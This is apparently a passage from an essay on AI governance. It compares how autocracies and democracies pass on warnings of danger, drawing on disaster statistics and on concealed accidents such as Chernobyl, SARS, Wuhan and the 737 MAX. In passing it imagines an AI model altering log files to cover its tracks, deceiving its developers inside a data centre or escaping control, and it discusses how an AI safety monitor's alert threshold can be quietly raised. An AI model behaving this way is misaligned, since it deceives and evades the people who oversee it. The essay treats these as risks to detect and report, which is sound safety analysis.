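Other evidence suggests that AI serves autocrats fairly well. In *AI-tocracy*, the economist David Yang studied Chinese government contracts for facial recognition. He found that local unrest led governments to buy more AI for public security, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. This is compatible with the earlier evidence, because recognising a face on file is much easier than working out what a frightened population thinks.

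Eddie Yang's result is about censorship software. It applies more directly to AI that monitors other AI than to Chinese frontier models in general, and it would be a stretch to conclude that those models must be worse. If a laboratory trained a monitor on its own incident reports, and its staff had never dared to report a certain kind of failure, the monitor would have no examples of that failure to learn from. Foreign examples might help, as the Twitter posts did, but a state with the most capable systems might be the first to see some kinds of failure, before any foreign examples exist.

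### An engineer with an ambiguous sign

Suppose an engineer at a leading Chinese laboratory notices that a model has twice altered a log file after finishing a task. It might be trying to cover its tracks, but it's probably just a bug. She puts the chance of a real problem at 10 per cent. Say that reporting a real problem is worth 3 to her and reporting a false alarm costs her 1. Keeping quiet about a real problem costs her 5 if anyone traces it to her, and there is a 20 per cent chance of that. Then

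Reporting: 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6

Silence: −0.1 × 0.2 × 5 = −0.1

She keeps quiet, even though her government would surely want to know about a one-in-ten chance that the model is deceiving people. The government could change her mind either by raising the penalty for silence from 5 to more than 30 or by reducing her loss from a false alarm from 1 to 0.4. A government known for harsh punishment can easily threaten the larger penalty, but it will struggle to convince her that a false alarm is safe.

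Most of the usual remedies would not get her report to the leadership. Petitions and newspapers work when outsiders can notice the harm, as the neighbours of a smelly rubbish depot can, but no outsider can see the log file. An inspection team might find it, but only if it arrived in time and included people who knew what to look for. Her best option is a confidential channel to someone outside the laboratory who understands the technology and has no stake in the model. Nothing about autocracy prevents the party from setting one up, but the official in charge would also need to be willing to take an uncertain warning to leaders who want to win the race with the United States.

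An American engineer would face a similar choice. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85 per cent said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. Managers racing to release a model have little patience with false alarms either. The American has more places to go if her managers ignore her, including journalists, the courts and Congress, although whistleblowers at AI companies take risks too. She might well tell nobody if her only evidence were as weak as two altered log files.

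Automated monitoring could send alerts straight from a laboratory's servers to the capital, so that local officials would no longer decide whether to report a problem. But someone still has to decide how suspicious a model's behaviour must be to trigger an alert. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes this problem in the surveillance of citizens. If a system scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, and is 99 per cent accurate, it will catch most of the ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The same would be true of a million AI agent sessions, ten of them dangerous. Someone would have to investigate about 10,000 false alarms or raise the threshold and miss more of the dangerous sessions.

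Whoever sets the threshold may have the same reasons to hide bad news as the propaganda officials had. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect local officials to suppress alerts when their leaders demand stability, and to inflate them when the leaders demand vigilance. Officials can also abuse an automated system, as they reportedly did in Henan province in 2022, when they turned bank depositors' COVID health codes red to stop the depositors from travelling to a protest.

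So automation can remove four of the five reporting layers and still leave the incentive to withhold warnings. A monitor that reports 90 per cent of dangerous behaviour directly to the centre is far better than five layers that together pass on a third of the warnings. But if a nervous manager sets the monitor to report only 20 per cent, the centre is worse off than before. The centre may not realise this, because leaders are inclined, as Anastasopoulos and Lian put it, to "mistake measurement for knowledge".

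Unlike an official's silence, a change to a safety monitor's threshold can leave a record. Since 2022 China has required major platforms to file details of their recommendation algorithms with the internet regulator and to update the filings when the algorithms change. A similar rule for safety monitors would let an inspector see that someone had raised the threshold, but the check would be reliable only if the inspector's promotion did not depend on the people who raised it.

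## Statistics on disasters, deaths and regime type

If officials in autocracies keep bad news from their rulers, we would expect disasters to kill more people there. Researchers have compared deaths from famines, earthquakes and epidemics under different kinds of government, and most find that fewer people die in democracies. But the evidence is weaker than it first appears, and some of it suggests the opposite.

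### Famines and earthquakes

The economist Amartya Sen argued that famines do not happen in working democracies with a free press. The usual comparison is between China, where the famine of the Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of people, and independent India, which has had no famine on that scale. *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters* (Quiroz Flores and Smith, 2012) quotes Sen's view that governments answerable to voters and newspapers would have "good reasons to do their best to eradicate famine". It also cites a study by Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess that is useful because it compares governments within one country. They found that Indian state governments responded more to disasters where people had better access to information and more power over politicians at elections.

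Sen also pointed out that Indian democracy did far less about everyday hunger, which rarely makes the news. A gradual loss of control over AI might look more like everyday hunger than like a famine.

Matthew Kahn (2005) found that natural disasters kill fewer people in countries with better institutions, by which he meant democracy, good governance, low inequality and little ethnic division. Rich countries have about as many disasters as poor ones, as Costa (2012) notes in *Government Repression and the Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, so their lower death tolls aren't explained by having fewer disasters. But democracies also tend to be rich and well governed, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to democracy. Disasters as different as a heatwave in Europe and a flood in Pakistan are also hard to compare.

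Earthquakes are easier to compare because seismologists measure their strength, and governments can prevent many of the deaths by enforcing building codes. *Earthquake Propensity and the Politics of Mortality Prevention* (Keefer, Neumayer and Plümper, 2011) found that earthquakes kill fewer people in countries more prone to them, where preparation is more worthwhile. At the same level of earthquake risk, more people die in corrupt countries and in autocracies with weakly institutionalised ruling parties. An earlier working paper of the same title, which covered 1960 to 2005, found lower mortality in older democracies than in younger ones, and lower mortality in autocracies with highly institutionalised parties than in other autocracies.

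That is encouraging for China as a party-based state, but less so as it moves towards personalist rule. Even a strong party does not guarantee a low death toll. *Earthquake Mortality and Damage* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2011) reports that the 2008 Sichuan earthquake killed almost 90,000 people. Thousands of them were children in badly built schools.

Quiroz Flores and Smith explain the difference between regimes by the number of supporters a leader needs. A leader who depends on a few generals or officials can win their loyalty with favours, but one who depends on millions of voters has too many to reward individually and must provide things that benefit everyone, such as flood defences. They found that a high death toll leads to more protests in democracies and shortens leaders' time in office. In autocracies, disasters led to protests and to leaders losing power, but the death toll made little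 difference. Disasters can crowd angry people together in camps and damage the state's ability to repress them.

An autocrat therefore has good reason to fear a disaster but little reason to spend money on reducing the death toll. This is bad for people in earthquake zones, because nobody can prevent an earthquake. It is less worrying for AI, because a ruler who fears an AI disaster can try to prevent it.

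### Epidemics

McMann and Tisch (2021), in *Democratic Regimes and Epidemic Deaths*, estimate that epidemics kill about 70 per cent fewer people in the most democratic countries than in the most authoritarian ones. They started from a database of 1,490 epidemics between 1900 and 2019 and gave each country a democracy score from 0 to 1 for the year before the epidemic began. The model behind the estimate uses 1,221 of these epidemics and allows for population, urbanisation and region. Moving from 0 to 1 on the democracy scale changes the natural logarithm of deaths by −1.207, which multiplies the number of deaths by

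e^(−1.207) ≈ 0.30

The predicted toll of an average epidemic falls from about 67 deaths to about 19.

The estimate is less reliable than it sounds. Only 43 of the 1,221 observations come from democracies, so the model mostly compares autocracies with countries that fall between autocracy and democracy. The model explains less than 8 per cent of the variation in deaths. A quarter of the epidemics killed 15 people or fewer and a quarter killed 147 or more, a much wider spread than the gap between 67 and 19.

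When McMann and Tisch add public health spending, the advantage falls to about 49 per cent and is only weakly significant. They argue that democracy saves lives partly by raising health spending, so controlling for it hides part of the effect. This is a fair point, but the model with health spending also has a third fewer observations.

McMann and Tisch also looked at which parts of democracy mattered. Countries had fewer deaths if they had free and fair elections, or legislatures and courts that could check the executive. Freedom of expression made no clear difference, which counts against the idea that a free press is what protects democracies from disaster. McMann and Tisch expected this result, because people can also use free speech to spread misinformation and campaign against health measures. The press may matter more for AI, because altered log files are much easier to hide than a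 cholera outbreak.

Autocracies do not seem to have been much faster in an emergency either. In separate work on COVID-19, McMann and Tisch found that countries responded quickly whatever their political institutions, except for seven that had outbreaks in the first months.

### Emergency powers

Many constitutions let the government take extra powers in an emergency. These vary by country and may include dissolving parliament, suspending people's rights, seizing property or censoring the media. If concentrated power helped governments deal with emergencies, fewer people should die in emergencies in countries whose constitutions grant more of these powers.

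The opposite is true of natural disasters. In data on up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, they killed more people in countries whose executive had greater emergency powers, even after adjusting for the number of people affected. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of this association. How easily a government could declare an emergency made no overall difference.

This is probably the most direct statistical evidence against the supposed advantage of centralised decisions. But the pattern was much the same whether or not a government had declared an emergency, which is odd if the emergency powers caused the harm. Perhaps governments that want such powers are also worse at looking after people.

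Disaster relief is also a different task from stopping an AI project. Rescuers need information from thousands of places and the cooperation of the people who live there, and a government that censors the media may get less of both. A ruler who wants to switch off a data centre needs one accurate report and one obedient engineer, so centralised restraint could still work for AI even where disaster relief fails.

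### When democracy doesn't help

Ahlbom and Povitkina (2016) argue in *Gimme Shelter* that voters can demand protection from disasters, but a corrupt or incompetent administration won't deliver it. They tested this on 125 countries, scoring each from 0 to 10 on democracy and on institutional quality, which combines control of corruption, law and order, and the competence of the bureaucracy. Their democracy score also takes account of how equally a country shares out power and public services. If *Q* is institutional quality, one extra point of democracy changes the logarithm of the number of people affected per disaster by

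0.471 − 0.106 × *Q*

At *Q* = 2, one more point of democracy is associated with about 30 per cent more people affected, while at *Q* = 8 it is associated with about 31 per cent fewer. The increase is statistically clear only when *Q* is below about 3, the level of Bangladesh, and the decrease only when *Q* is above about 6, the level of Poland.

If American institutions are as good as usually thought, the United States is among the countries where democracy helps protect people from disasters. China is harder to place. In Ahlbom and Povitkina's data, it is above average for institutional quality and below average for democracy, and good institutions did not seem to protect people in undemocratic countries. Surprisingly, in the least democratic countries, better institutions were associated with more people affected, but this may only mean that competent officials count victims more thoroughly.

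The main analysis also leaves out Singapore, Qatar and some other well-run autocracies because their democracy scores were missing. It counts people who needed urgent help, not deaths. Ahlbom and Povitkina found the pattern when they compared countries with one another, but they found no significant effect when they followed the same country over time. So the results do not show that a country becomes safer by becoming more democratic.

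Costa found another exception when she compared deaths from natural disasters between 1987 and 2008 with countries' scores on a five-point scale of state terror. More repressive countries lost more people overall, but the death toll was highest in the middle of the scale. The harshest governments may prepare well because they expect no foreign help, or because their hold on power is fragile, which would support the regime-fear argument. They may also underreport deaths.

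### Deaths that nobody reports

Many of the numbers in these comparisons come from governments, and some governments falsify them. Luis Martínez checked official economic growth against satellite images of lights at night. Growing economies usually give off more light, and governments cannot easily fake what a satellite records. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. Martínez estimated that the most authoritarian governments exaggerate yearly growth by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3, so a true rate of 4 per cent would be reported as 4.6 to 5.2 per cent. Other researchers estimated that China's real growth between 2008 and 2016 was 1.7 percentage points below the official figures.

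With deaths, false reporting can reverse a ranking. Take two invented countries with equal populations:

| | Autocracy | Democracy |
|---|---|---|
| True deaths | 1,000 | 600 |
| Share reported | 40% | 90% |
| Reported deaths | 400 | 540 |

The democracy lost far fewer people but appears to have done worse. With these true death tolls, that happens whenever the autocracy's reporting rate is less than 60 per cent of the democracy's.

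Something like this may have happened with COVID-19. *Political regime and COVID 19 death rate* (Cassan and Van Steenvoort, 2021) compared 137 countries over the first year of the pandemic. By the end of that year, the reported death rate was 3.7 times as high in democracies as in autocracies. Allowing for differences such as the age of the population and the number of hospital beds removed nearly all of the gap in the first months, but not the later gap. Differences in how strict lockdowns were didn't explain the later gap either, so there was little sign that autocracies were handling the pandemic better. Cassan and Van Steenvoort think autocracies were probably manipulating their data, and that about 400,000 deaths may have gone unreported as a result.

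They reached that number by elimination, so it may include the effects of differences they failed to measure. Excess deaths, meaning deaths above what earlier trends would predict, provide a separate check because they include COVID-19 deaths that doctors or officials attributed to something else. Estimates for nearly 200 countries up to the end of 2021 show that autocracies had more excess deaths for each COVID-19 death they reported. After allowing for health systems, record-keeping and the population's vulnerability, each rise of 0.1 on a democracy scale from 0 to 1 went with a fall of about 6 per cent in that ratio. Autocracies' daily figures also had too little random variation to look natural. Dishonesty was only part of the problem, because weak health systems explained more of the undercounting than regime type did.

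Concealment can bias the comparison in either direction, so the true advantage of democracies may be larger or smaller than McMann and Tisch found. Hiding deaths makes autocracies look safer than they are, but hiding whole epidemics can make them look worse. An epidemic normally enters the database only if it kills at least ten people, makes at least 100 need medical help, or leads the government to declare an emergency or appeal for foreign aid. Suppose an autocracy has nine epidemics that kill 20 people each and one that kills 500. The true average is 68 deaths per epidemic, but if the government hides the nine small ones, the average in the database will be 500. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

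### Why variance matters for a rare catastrophe

Economists disagree about whether democracies grow faster on average, but far fewer dispute that growth varies more among autocracies. Between 1990 and 2009, income per head shrank over a decade in 28 per cent of cases for autocracies, against 7 per cent for democracies. Autocracies also grew very fast more often, exceeding 10 per cent a year in 5.5 per cent of cases, against 0.6 per cent for democracies. The difference in volatility remains after allowing for wars and dependence on oil and minerals.

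One likely reason is that more depends on who is in charge in an autocracy. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied leaders who died of natural causes in office. In autocracies, economic growth tended to change afterwards, for better or worse, and it changed most where the leader had faced few constraints. In democracies, it did not change systematically.

For a rare catastrophe, this spread can matter more than the average. Suppose, purely for illustration, that countries' scores for care with dangerous AI follow a bell curve within each regime type, and that a country loses control if it scores below 20. Democracies average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and autocracies average 55 with a standard deviation of 15. A democracy falls below 20 about 0.13 per cent of the time and an autocracy about 1 per cent of the time, so autocracies are roughly seven times as likely to lose control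 despite being more careful on average.

The calculation is for an autocracy picked at random, not a specific country such as China. Much of the spread comes from differences between countries such as Singapore and Zaire, which we can ignore if we know which country is in the lead. The rest comes from changes in leaders and policies within a country. A country's growth is more volatile when the country is less democratic, but this within-country effect is only about a third as large as the effect between countries. Well-organised ruling parties may reduce the volatility, though the evidence is weak.

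### From earthquakes to AI

The hazards in these studies are mostly natural and familiar. Plümper and Neumayer think democracies handle earthquakes better partly because they respond more strongly to a known risk. Where earthquakes are rare, strict building codes can lose a government votes because people see no need for them. Plümper and Neumayer expect the same earthquake to kill many more people in Spain than in Japan, although both are democracies. No country has ever lost control of an advanced AI system in the sense that matters here, so for this risk every country is more like Spain. Voters who have never seen such a disaster may resent paying to prevent it, and an autocrat would find it easier than an elected government to ignore that resentment.

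Autocrats also have a stronger personal reason to worry about AI than about earthquakes. Plümper and Neumayer note that a small elite can live in solid buildings and let other people's houses fall down. No building would protect a ruler from an AI system that had taken over his government, so if he understood the danger, he would have a personal motive to prevent it.

Economic growth is in one way a better comparison than earthquakes, because governments help to cause economic disasters, as they might with AI. But researchers studying growth have thousands of observations from many countries, while the case considered here involves one new technology and one leading state. A model that explains 8 per cent of the variation in epidemic deaths would be a poor guide to a single epidemic in China, let alone to something that has never happened. These statistics are a reason to doubt that concentrated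 power generally makes a country safer, but the 70 per cent figure is not an estimate of how much safer a democracy would be with AI.

Democratic leaders prepare for floods because they expect voters to punish them afterwards if they don't, but there might be no next election after an irreversible loss of control. If voters heard about smaller AI accidents, they could still learn from them and demand better precautions before a large one.

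## Case histories of concealed accidents

People can learn from a small accident only if they hear about it. In 1975 an accident at a nuclear plant near Leningrad released radioactive material. Chernobyl used the same type of reactor, but its operators never learned what had caused the accident, and in April 1986 one of their reactors exploded.

Case histories sometimes show which step failed in a disaster, which statistics rarely do. They also show that secrecy can help cause an accident by keeping a warning from the people who need it, and can stop people from protecting themselves afterwards.

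### The flaw in the Chernobyl reactor

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was an RBMK, a Soviet design with a graphite core cooled by boiling water. The water also absorbed some of the neutrons that kept the chain reaction going. If the reactor grew hotter, more water turned to steam. Steam absorbed fewer neutrons, so the reaction sped up and made still more steam. Other effects normally outweighed this one, but not when operators had pulled nearly all the control rods out of the core.

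The control rods were also flawed. Operators slowed the reaction by lowering rods of neutron-absorbing material into the core. A length of graphite hung beneath the absorber, and when operators raised a rod fully, 1.25 metres of water filled the space below the graphite. When they lowered the rod again, the graphite pushed that water out of the bottom of the core. Because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reaction there could speed up before the absorber arrived. Under some conditions, an emergency shutdown would begin by increasing the reactor's power.

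The danger depended on how many rods were already partly in the core. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers included a Soviet commission's findings in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7. The commission found that the emergency system strongly slowed the reaction when the equivalent of about 30 rods was in the core, but sped it up for the first eight seconds when the equivalent of seven was. Shlyakhter and Wilson's *Chernobyl* (1992) puts the number on the night of the accident at seven.

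The crew were testing whether a slowing turbine could run the cooling pumps during a power cut. They had planned to run the test at 700 megawatts, but the reactor's output dropped unexpectedly and they couldn't restore it, so they went ahead at 200. At about 1:23 a.m. on 26 April an engineer pressed the emergency button, and within seconds the reactor exploded.

Nobody knows what started the surge, but the IAEA's advisers think the rods were probably a decisive factor. They also blame the crew for changing the test on the spot. The crew had broken a rule requiring the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but the rulebook treated this minimum as a way to keep the power evenly spread, not as a safeguard against an explosion. The computer that calculated the number of rods was 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes.

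### Warnings before 1986

Officials blamed the Leningrad accident on a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. Members of a ministry commission set up afterwards understood that the reactor's design was at fault, and in 1976 the institute that provided scientific advice on the reactor called for a faster emergency shutdown system. Nobody installed one until after Chernobyl, and nobody told the people running the other RBMK plants the real cause. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the fatal test at Chernobyl, testified that he had not known of earlier accidents at RBMK reactors.

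Engineers found the flaw in the rods in late 1983, while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl's reactor 4. The scientific advisers warned that the effect was extremely dangerous. The chief designer's organisation told all the RBMK plants that it intended to limit how many rods operators could pull out completely. It never imposed the limit or changed the rods. According to the IAEA, people apparently forgot about the matter.

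Engineers noticed the flaw and reported it, but the people in charge didn't take it seriously enough to act. Many of them thought the dangerous conditions would never occur, and the designers had not calculated what would happen if they did. This is partly why nobody explained the danger to the operators. Another reason is that the industry supervised itself. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building was responsible for the reactor's design, and until 1984 the state committee for nuclear safety was a division of that ministry.

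The KGB, the Soviet secret police, was collecting reports of problems at the Chernobyl plant. In August 1984, it passed on specialists' warnings that structural flaws could lead to accidents and contamination, in a report since published by the History and Public Policy Program, an American archive project. Rappler's *Unsealed Soviet archives reveal cover-ups at Chernobyl plant before disaster* (2021) describes a 1982 radiation release there that the authorities covered up, in the KGB's words, "to prevent panic and provocative rumors". According to LB.ua's *Purely Soviet (self-)destruction* (2026), the KGB reported construction flaws to the Communist Party, but not to the relevant ministry or to specialists.

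This case doesn't fit the dictator's information problem very well, because at least some bad news reached the party through a channel that bypassed the plant's managers, which is what a suspicious ruler would want. But the secret police couldn't redesign a reactor, and nobody told the operators who most needed to know about its flaws. A government afraid of AI could make the same mistake by collecting reports of dangerous models in the capital while forbidding laboratories to warn one another.

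Some writers put nearly all the blame on the political system, as in Reason's *Chernobyl Was a Communist Disaster, Not a Nuclear One* (2026). Shlyakhter and Wilson called the accident the inevitable outcome of bad design, bad management and bad communication, and largely blamed secrecy for the Soviet failure to manage technology safely. Secrecy explains why Dyatlov knew nothing about Leningrad, but it explains less about the rods, because the finding from Ignalina reached the other plants and changed nothing. A weak regulator and pressure to produce electricity, which democracies can also have, may have mattered as much.

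### From the explosion to the evacuation

After the Chernobyl explosion, officials kept bad news from their superiors. In *The Chernobyl Cover-Up*, the historian Plokhy (2018) writes that Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, was told by telephone at about 5 a.m. that the reactor was intact. Later that morning the plant's director signed a report that greatly understated the radiation, according to Higginbotham's *An Explosion Occurred in Power Unit No. 4*. The first official report to the Politburo, the party's top committee, passed on the health ministry's view that no evacuation was needed (reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl*, 2019).

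Radiation in Pripyat, the town where the plant's workers lived, had reached the level at which Soviet law required an automatic public warning, but one official after another ignored the requirement. The authorities cut the intercity telephone lines and forbade staff to tell their families what had happened. *Political Fallout* (2017) notes that the civil defence organisation wanted to inform people promptly and move them out of danger, while the party and the KGB were afraid of other things.

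Boris Shcherbina, the head of the government commission, reached Pripyat at about 8 p.m., more than 18 hours after the explosion. Until then no local official had dared to declare the reactor destroyed. An expert who had just come back from the plant demanded an evacuation, but the commission's senior medical officer hesitated. The rules didn't require evacuation until a person had received 75 roentgens, and the estimated dose was about 4.5 a day. Shcherbina then needed approval from his superiors. Two party secretaries said they couldn't give it, but the prime minister eventually did. The evacuation began on the afternoon of 27 April, about 36 hours after the explosion.

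A bad rule and honest confusion helped delay the evacuation, but the delay also shows a weakness of centralised power. The Ukrainian government gathered more than a thousand buses from Kiev and the surrounding area, but they waited for hours on nearby roads while officials looked for someone willing to approve an evacuation.

Outsiders learned of the Chernobyl accident because the wind carried radioactive dust to Sweden, where experts detected it and worked out almost all of what had happened (Savranskaya 2020, *Top Secret Chernobyl*). Soviet television announced the accident on 28 April. Two days later the party newspaper, *Pravda*, printed a short notice that mostly repeated the announcement, according to the Ukrainian Institute of National Memory.

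Secrecy continued to expose people to radiation. Cows ate contaminated grass, and children who drank their milk took in radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland. In early May, private citizens in south-eastern Belorussia urged children not to drink milk, and the authorities stopped them to prevent panic, according to Shlyakhter and Wilson. On 21 May a deputy health minister ordered Ukrainian doctors to record a nervous complaint instead of radiation exposure for patients without acute radiation sickness. A United Nations committee has attributed about 5,000 thyroid cancers, 15 of them fatal, to the accident, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*. Nobody knows how many of these cancers a prompt warning about milk would have prevented.

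### Fixing the reactor while hiding the cause

In July 1986 Shcherbina told the Politburo that RBMK reactors were "potentially dangerous" by design. The next day the KGB circulated a list of 26 secret topics, beginning with the true reasons for the Chernobyl accident. At a meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet experts blamed the operators almost entirely, and the IAEA's advisers found the explanation plausible. Analysts, apparently Western ones at first, then had to suggest the control rods' role in the accident for themselves. Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987. A Soviet commission's full account in 1991 led the IAEA's advisers to revise their conclusions.

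The repairs came much faster than the disclosure. Within a month and a half of the explosion, the Soviet authorities announced the main technical measures. Engineers added fixed absorbers to the cores and raised the minimum number of rods from 15 to 30. They later replaced the rods with a version that left no column of water below, and installed a fast shutdown system that acts in under 2.5 seconds. The commission noted that engineers had made clear proposals for fixing the control system's defects before the accident.

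These repairs are evidence both for and against centralised restraint. Once the leaders believed the design was dangerous, they could order changes at every RBMK plant, and they did so without admitting the flaw to the public. But they had held the same power since 1975 and did not use it until a reactor exploded.

### Anthrax, a dam and SARS

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. The KGB seized hospital records, but two pathologists hid tissue samples and notes. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues then showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

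Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet weapons programme who later moved to the United States, heard that a technician had removed a clogged air filter and left a note, but the supervisor forgot to copy it into the logbook, so the next shift started the machines without a filter. The story is second-hand, but if it is true, the warning was missed through ordinary carelessness, and secrecy caused harm only afterwards.

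The Banqiao dam in China's Henan province collapsed in August 1975 after a typhoon, along with dozens of smaller dams. Estimates of the death toll range from 26,000 to more than 200,000, depending partly on whether they include deaths from the hunger and disease that followed. Chen Xing, a hydrologist, had argued years earlier that the region's dams needed more sluice gates, but officials considered him too cautious and removed him from the work. China kept the official death toll secret until 2005.

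SARS, a new form of pneumonia, appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002. In late January experts sent the provincial health bureau a report marked top secret. It reportedly went unread for three days because nobody authorized to open it was available. The province told the public about the outbreak in February. In April China's health minister said that Beijing had 12 cases, but Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, wrote to the media that a single hospital in the city had 60. Within weeks the party dismissed the minister and Beijing's mayor, and the city's official count jumped from 37 to 339. The epidemic killed 774 people worldwide.

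### Wuhan and the system built after SARS

After SARS, China built an online system that let hospitals report infectious diseases directly to the national disease control centre. Reports had previously passed through county, city and provincial offices, and officials at each level could delay or change them. The new system bypassed those offices, and automated monitoring of AI might do the same.

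China's disease reporting system worked well for known diseases, but a new disease had no entry. The system had a category for pneumonia of unknown cause, but hospitals were supposed to consult experts before using it, which gave local officials a chance to intervene. When Wuhan's doctors began to see such patients in December 2019, hospitals deferred to the city's health officials instead of entering cases themselves. Dr Zhang Jixian reported an unusual cluster to the district authorities on 27 December. National disease control officials learned of the outbreak when the city's internal notices leaked online on 30 December.

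Wuhan announced 27 cases on 31 December and said there was no clear evidence of the disease spreading between people. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat. Local officials also limited which patients counted as cases, and they announced no new cases for much of the time that the city and province were holding their annual political meetings.

The central government also withheld information. On 14 January the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials in a closed meeting that the outbreak was the most serious challenge since SARS. The public did not learn that the disease was spreading between people until 20 January. Three days later the government locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million. Researchers at the University of Southampton estimated that acting one week earlier would have reduced cases in China by 66 per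 cent, and three weeks earlier by 95 per cent.

This case is probably the closest parallel to AI, because China's leaders knew about the reporting problem and had spent years trying to fix it. A direct channel helps only if people at the bottom can use it without asking permission. It is also least reliable for new kinds of events, because someone has to interpret them before reporting them. A law in force since November 2025 lets Chinese medical workers bypass the usual hierarchy when they report health emergencies. A Chinese AI engineer who saw a model behave in a way that fitted no existing category would need a similar right to report it.

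### The same questions for democracies

In October 1957 a reactor caught fire at Windscale, in the north of England, where Britain was making plutonium for nuclear weapons. Staff had been heating the core to release energy that had built up in the graphite. Earlier heatings had become harder to complete, and they had neither a proper manual nor enough instruments in the right places. The authorities told the public about the fire within about a day. Two days after workers discovered it, officials began to stop the sale of milk from nearby farms. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Soviet officials prevented private citizens from urging the same measure.

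But the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, withheld the full inquiry report because he feared it would harm nuclear cooperation with the United States. He published a shorter version that put more blame on the staff. The full report came out only in 1988, about 30 years after the fire, so Britain withheld it for roughly as long as China withheld the Banqiao death toll.

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open on 28 March 1979. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977. Operators there had made the same mistake, but they caught it in time, and the reactor was at low power. In early 1978, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, urged the company to send its customers new instructions. His memo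 stalled between departments, and the operators at Three Mile Island never received the warning. The federal regulator also knew about Davis-Besse and didn't alert other plants.

This looks a lot like the failure to pass on the lessons of Leningrad, even though no secret police force was involved. But after the accident at Three Mile Island, reporters had the story within hours, a presidential commission published its findings that October, and the industry set up an institute to share operating experience. The IAEA praised these reforms and noted that the Soviet Union had not acted on the accident's lessons, although they were public.

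Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the plane's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual. After a crash in Indonesia killed 189 people in October 2018, the company told airlines about the software. The American regulator estimated that, without a fix, the planes could have about 15 more fatal crashes over their lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157 people. China grounded the plane the next day, two days before the United States did.

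### Comparing the cases

| Case | Precursor known | Who knew of it | Time to public disclosure | Who disclosed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banqiao, 1975 | Too few sluice gates | Dam officials | 30 years for the official death toll | Chinese government | Yes, in the rebuilt dam |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Perhaps a missing filter | One supervisor | 13 years for the cause | Yeltsin | Unclear |
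| Chernobyl, 1986 | Leningrad and Ignalina | Designers and ministry; plants in part | 2 days; 5 years for the full cause | Sweden, then Soviet television | Yes, after the explosion |
| SARS, 2002–03 | Early cases | Provincial health officials | 3 months; 5 for Beijing's true count | Guangdong officials, then a surgeon | Yes, a new reporting system |
| Wuhan, 2019–20 | Early cases | Local health officials | 4 days from Zhang's report; 24 for spread between people | Leaked notices, then officials | Partly, by a later law |
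| Windscale, 1957 | Difficult earlier heatings | Plant staff | 1 day; 30 years for the full report | British authorities | Reactors closed |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Davis-Besse | Manufacturer and regulator | Hours | Company and press | Yes |
| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Simulator test | Boeing | About 2 weeks for the software | Boeing | Only after a second crash |

In nearly every case, whatever the form of government, somebody had a warning before the accident. These democracies were mostly faster to tell the public afterwards, which let outsiders investigate, but they were not clearly better at getting the warning to the people who needed it in time. Disclosure and investigation after an accident help only if there is still time to correct the mistake.

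Governments could also hide accidents for longer when the harm stayed within their borders. Radiation from Chernobyl reached Sweden, and the Soviet government had to admit the accident within days. The Sverdlovsk spores fell on one city and the countryside around it, and the Banqiao flood stayed inside China. An AI system that escaped onto the internet might attract attention abroad as quickly as Chernobyl did, but one that deceived its developers inside a single data centre would leave nothing for foreigners to detect.

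### Accidents nobody hears about

Historians can study only the concealed accidents that somebody eventually revealed. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded near Kyshtym in the Urals, and the Soviet government said nothing. When the exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev mentioned the disaster in 1976, the head of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed the story as rubbish. Bodanski (2004) lists a partial meltdown in Canada in 1952 among major reactor accidents, but notes that accounts of reactor accidents in the Soviet bloc before Chernobyl are disputed. A count of known accidents may therefore make an open country look more dangerous than a secretive one.

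Democracies have hidden dangers successfully too. In 1978 the engineer of the Citicorp skyscraper in New York realised that a strong storm could bring it down. Welders strengthened the building at night, and the public didn't find out until 1995. If the secret had been kept, nobody could count the case as either a failure or a success.

Accident histories also exaggerate how often people ignore warnings. Suppose engineers pass on 95 of every 100 serious warnings, and managers fix all 95 problems. Every accident will then come from the other five, and every history will contain an ignored warning, even though the system works 95 per cent of the time. Warnings are also easier to recognise in hindsight. Shcherbina told the Politburo that there had been 381 emergency shutdowns at plants with RBMK reactors during one five-year plan. An official who read about all of them might well not have known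 which to worry about.

People might not get a chance to apply the lessons of the first serious AI accident. Soviet engineers could redesign the control rods after Chernobyl because the explosion destroyed one reactor and left the others under their control. Boeing's 737 MAX crashed twice, and there was still time to ground the remaining planes. If a misaligned AI system escaped and people could not regain control, a faster investigation would hardly help. People would have to act on warnings before the accident, which democracies have often failed to do as well.

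## Studies of leaders who decide alone on technology

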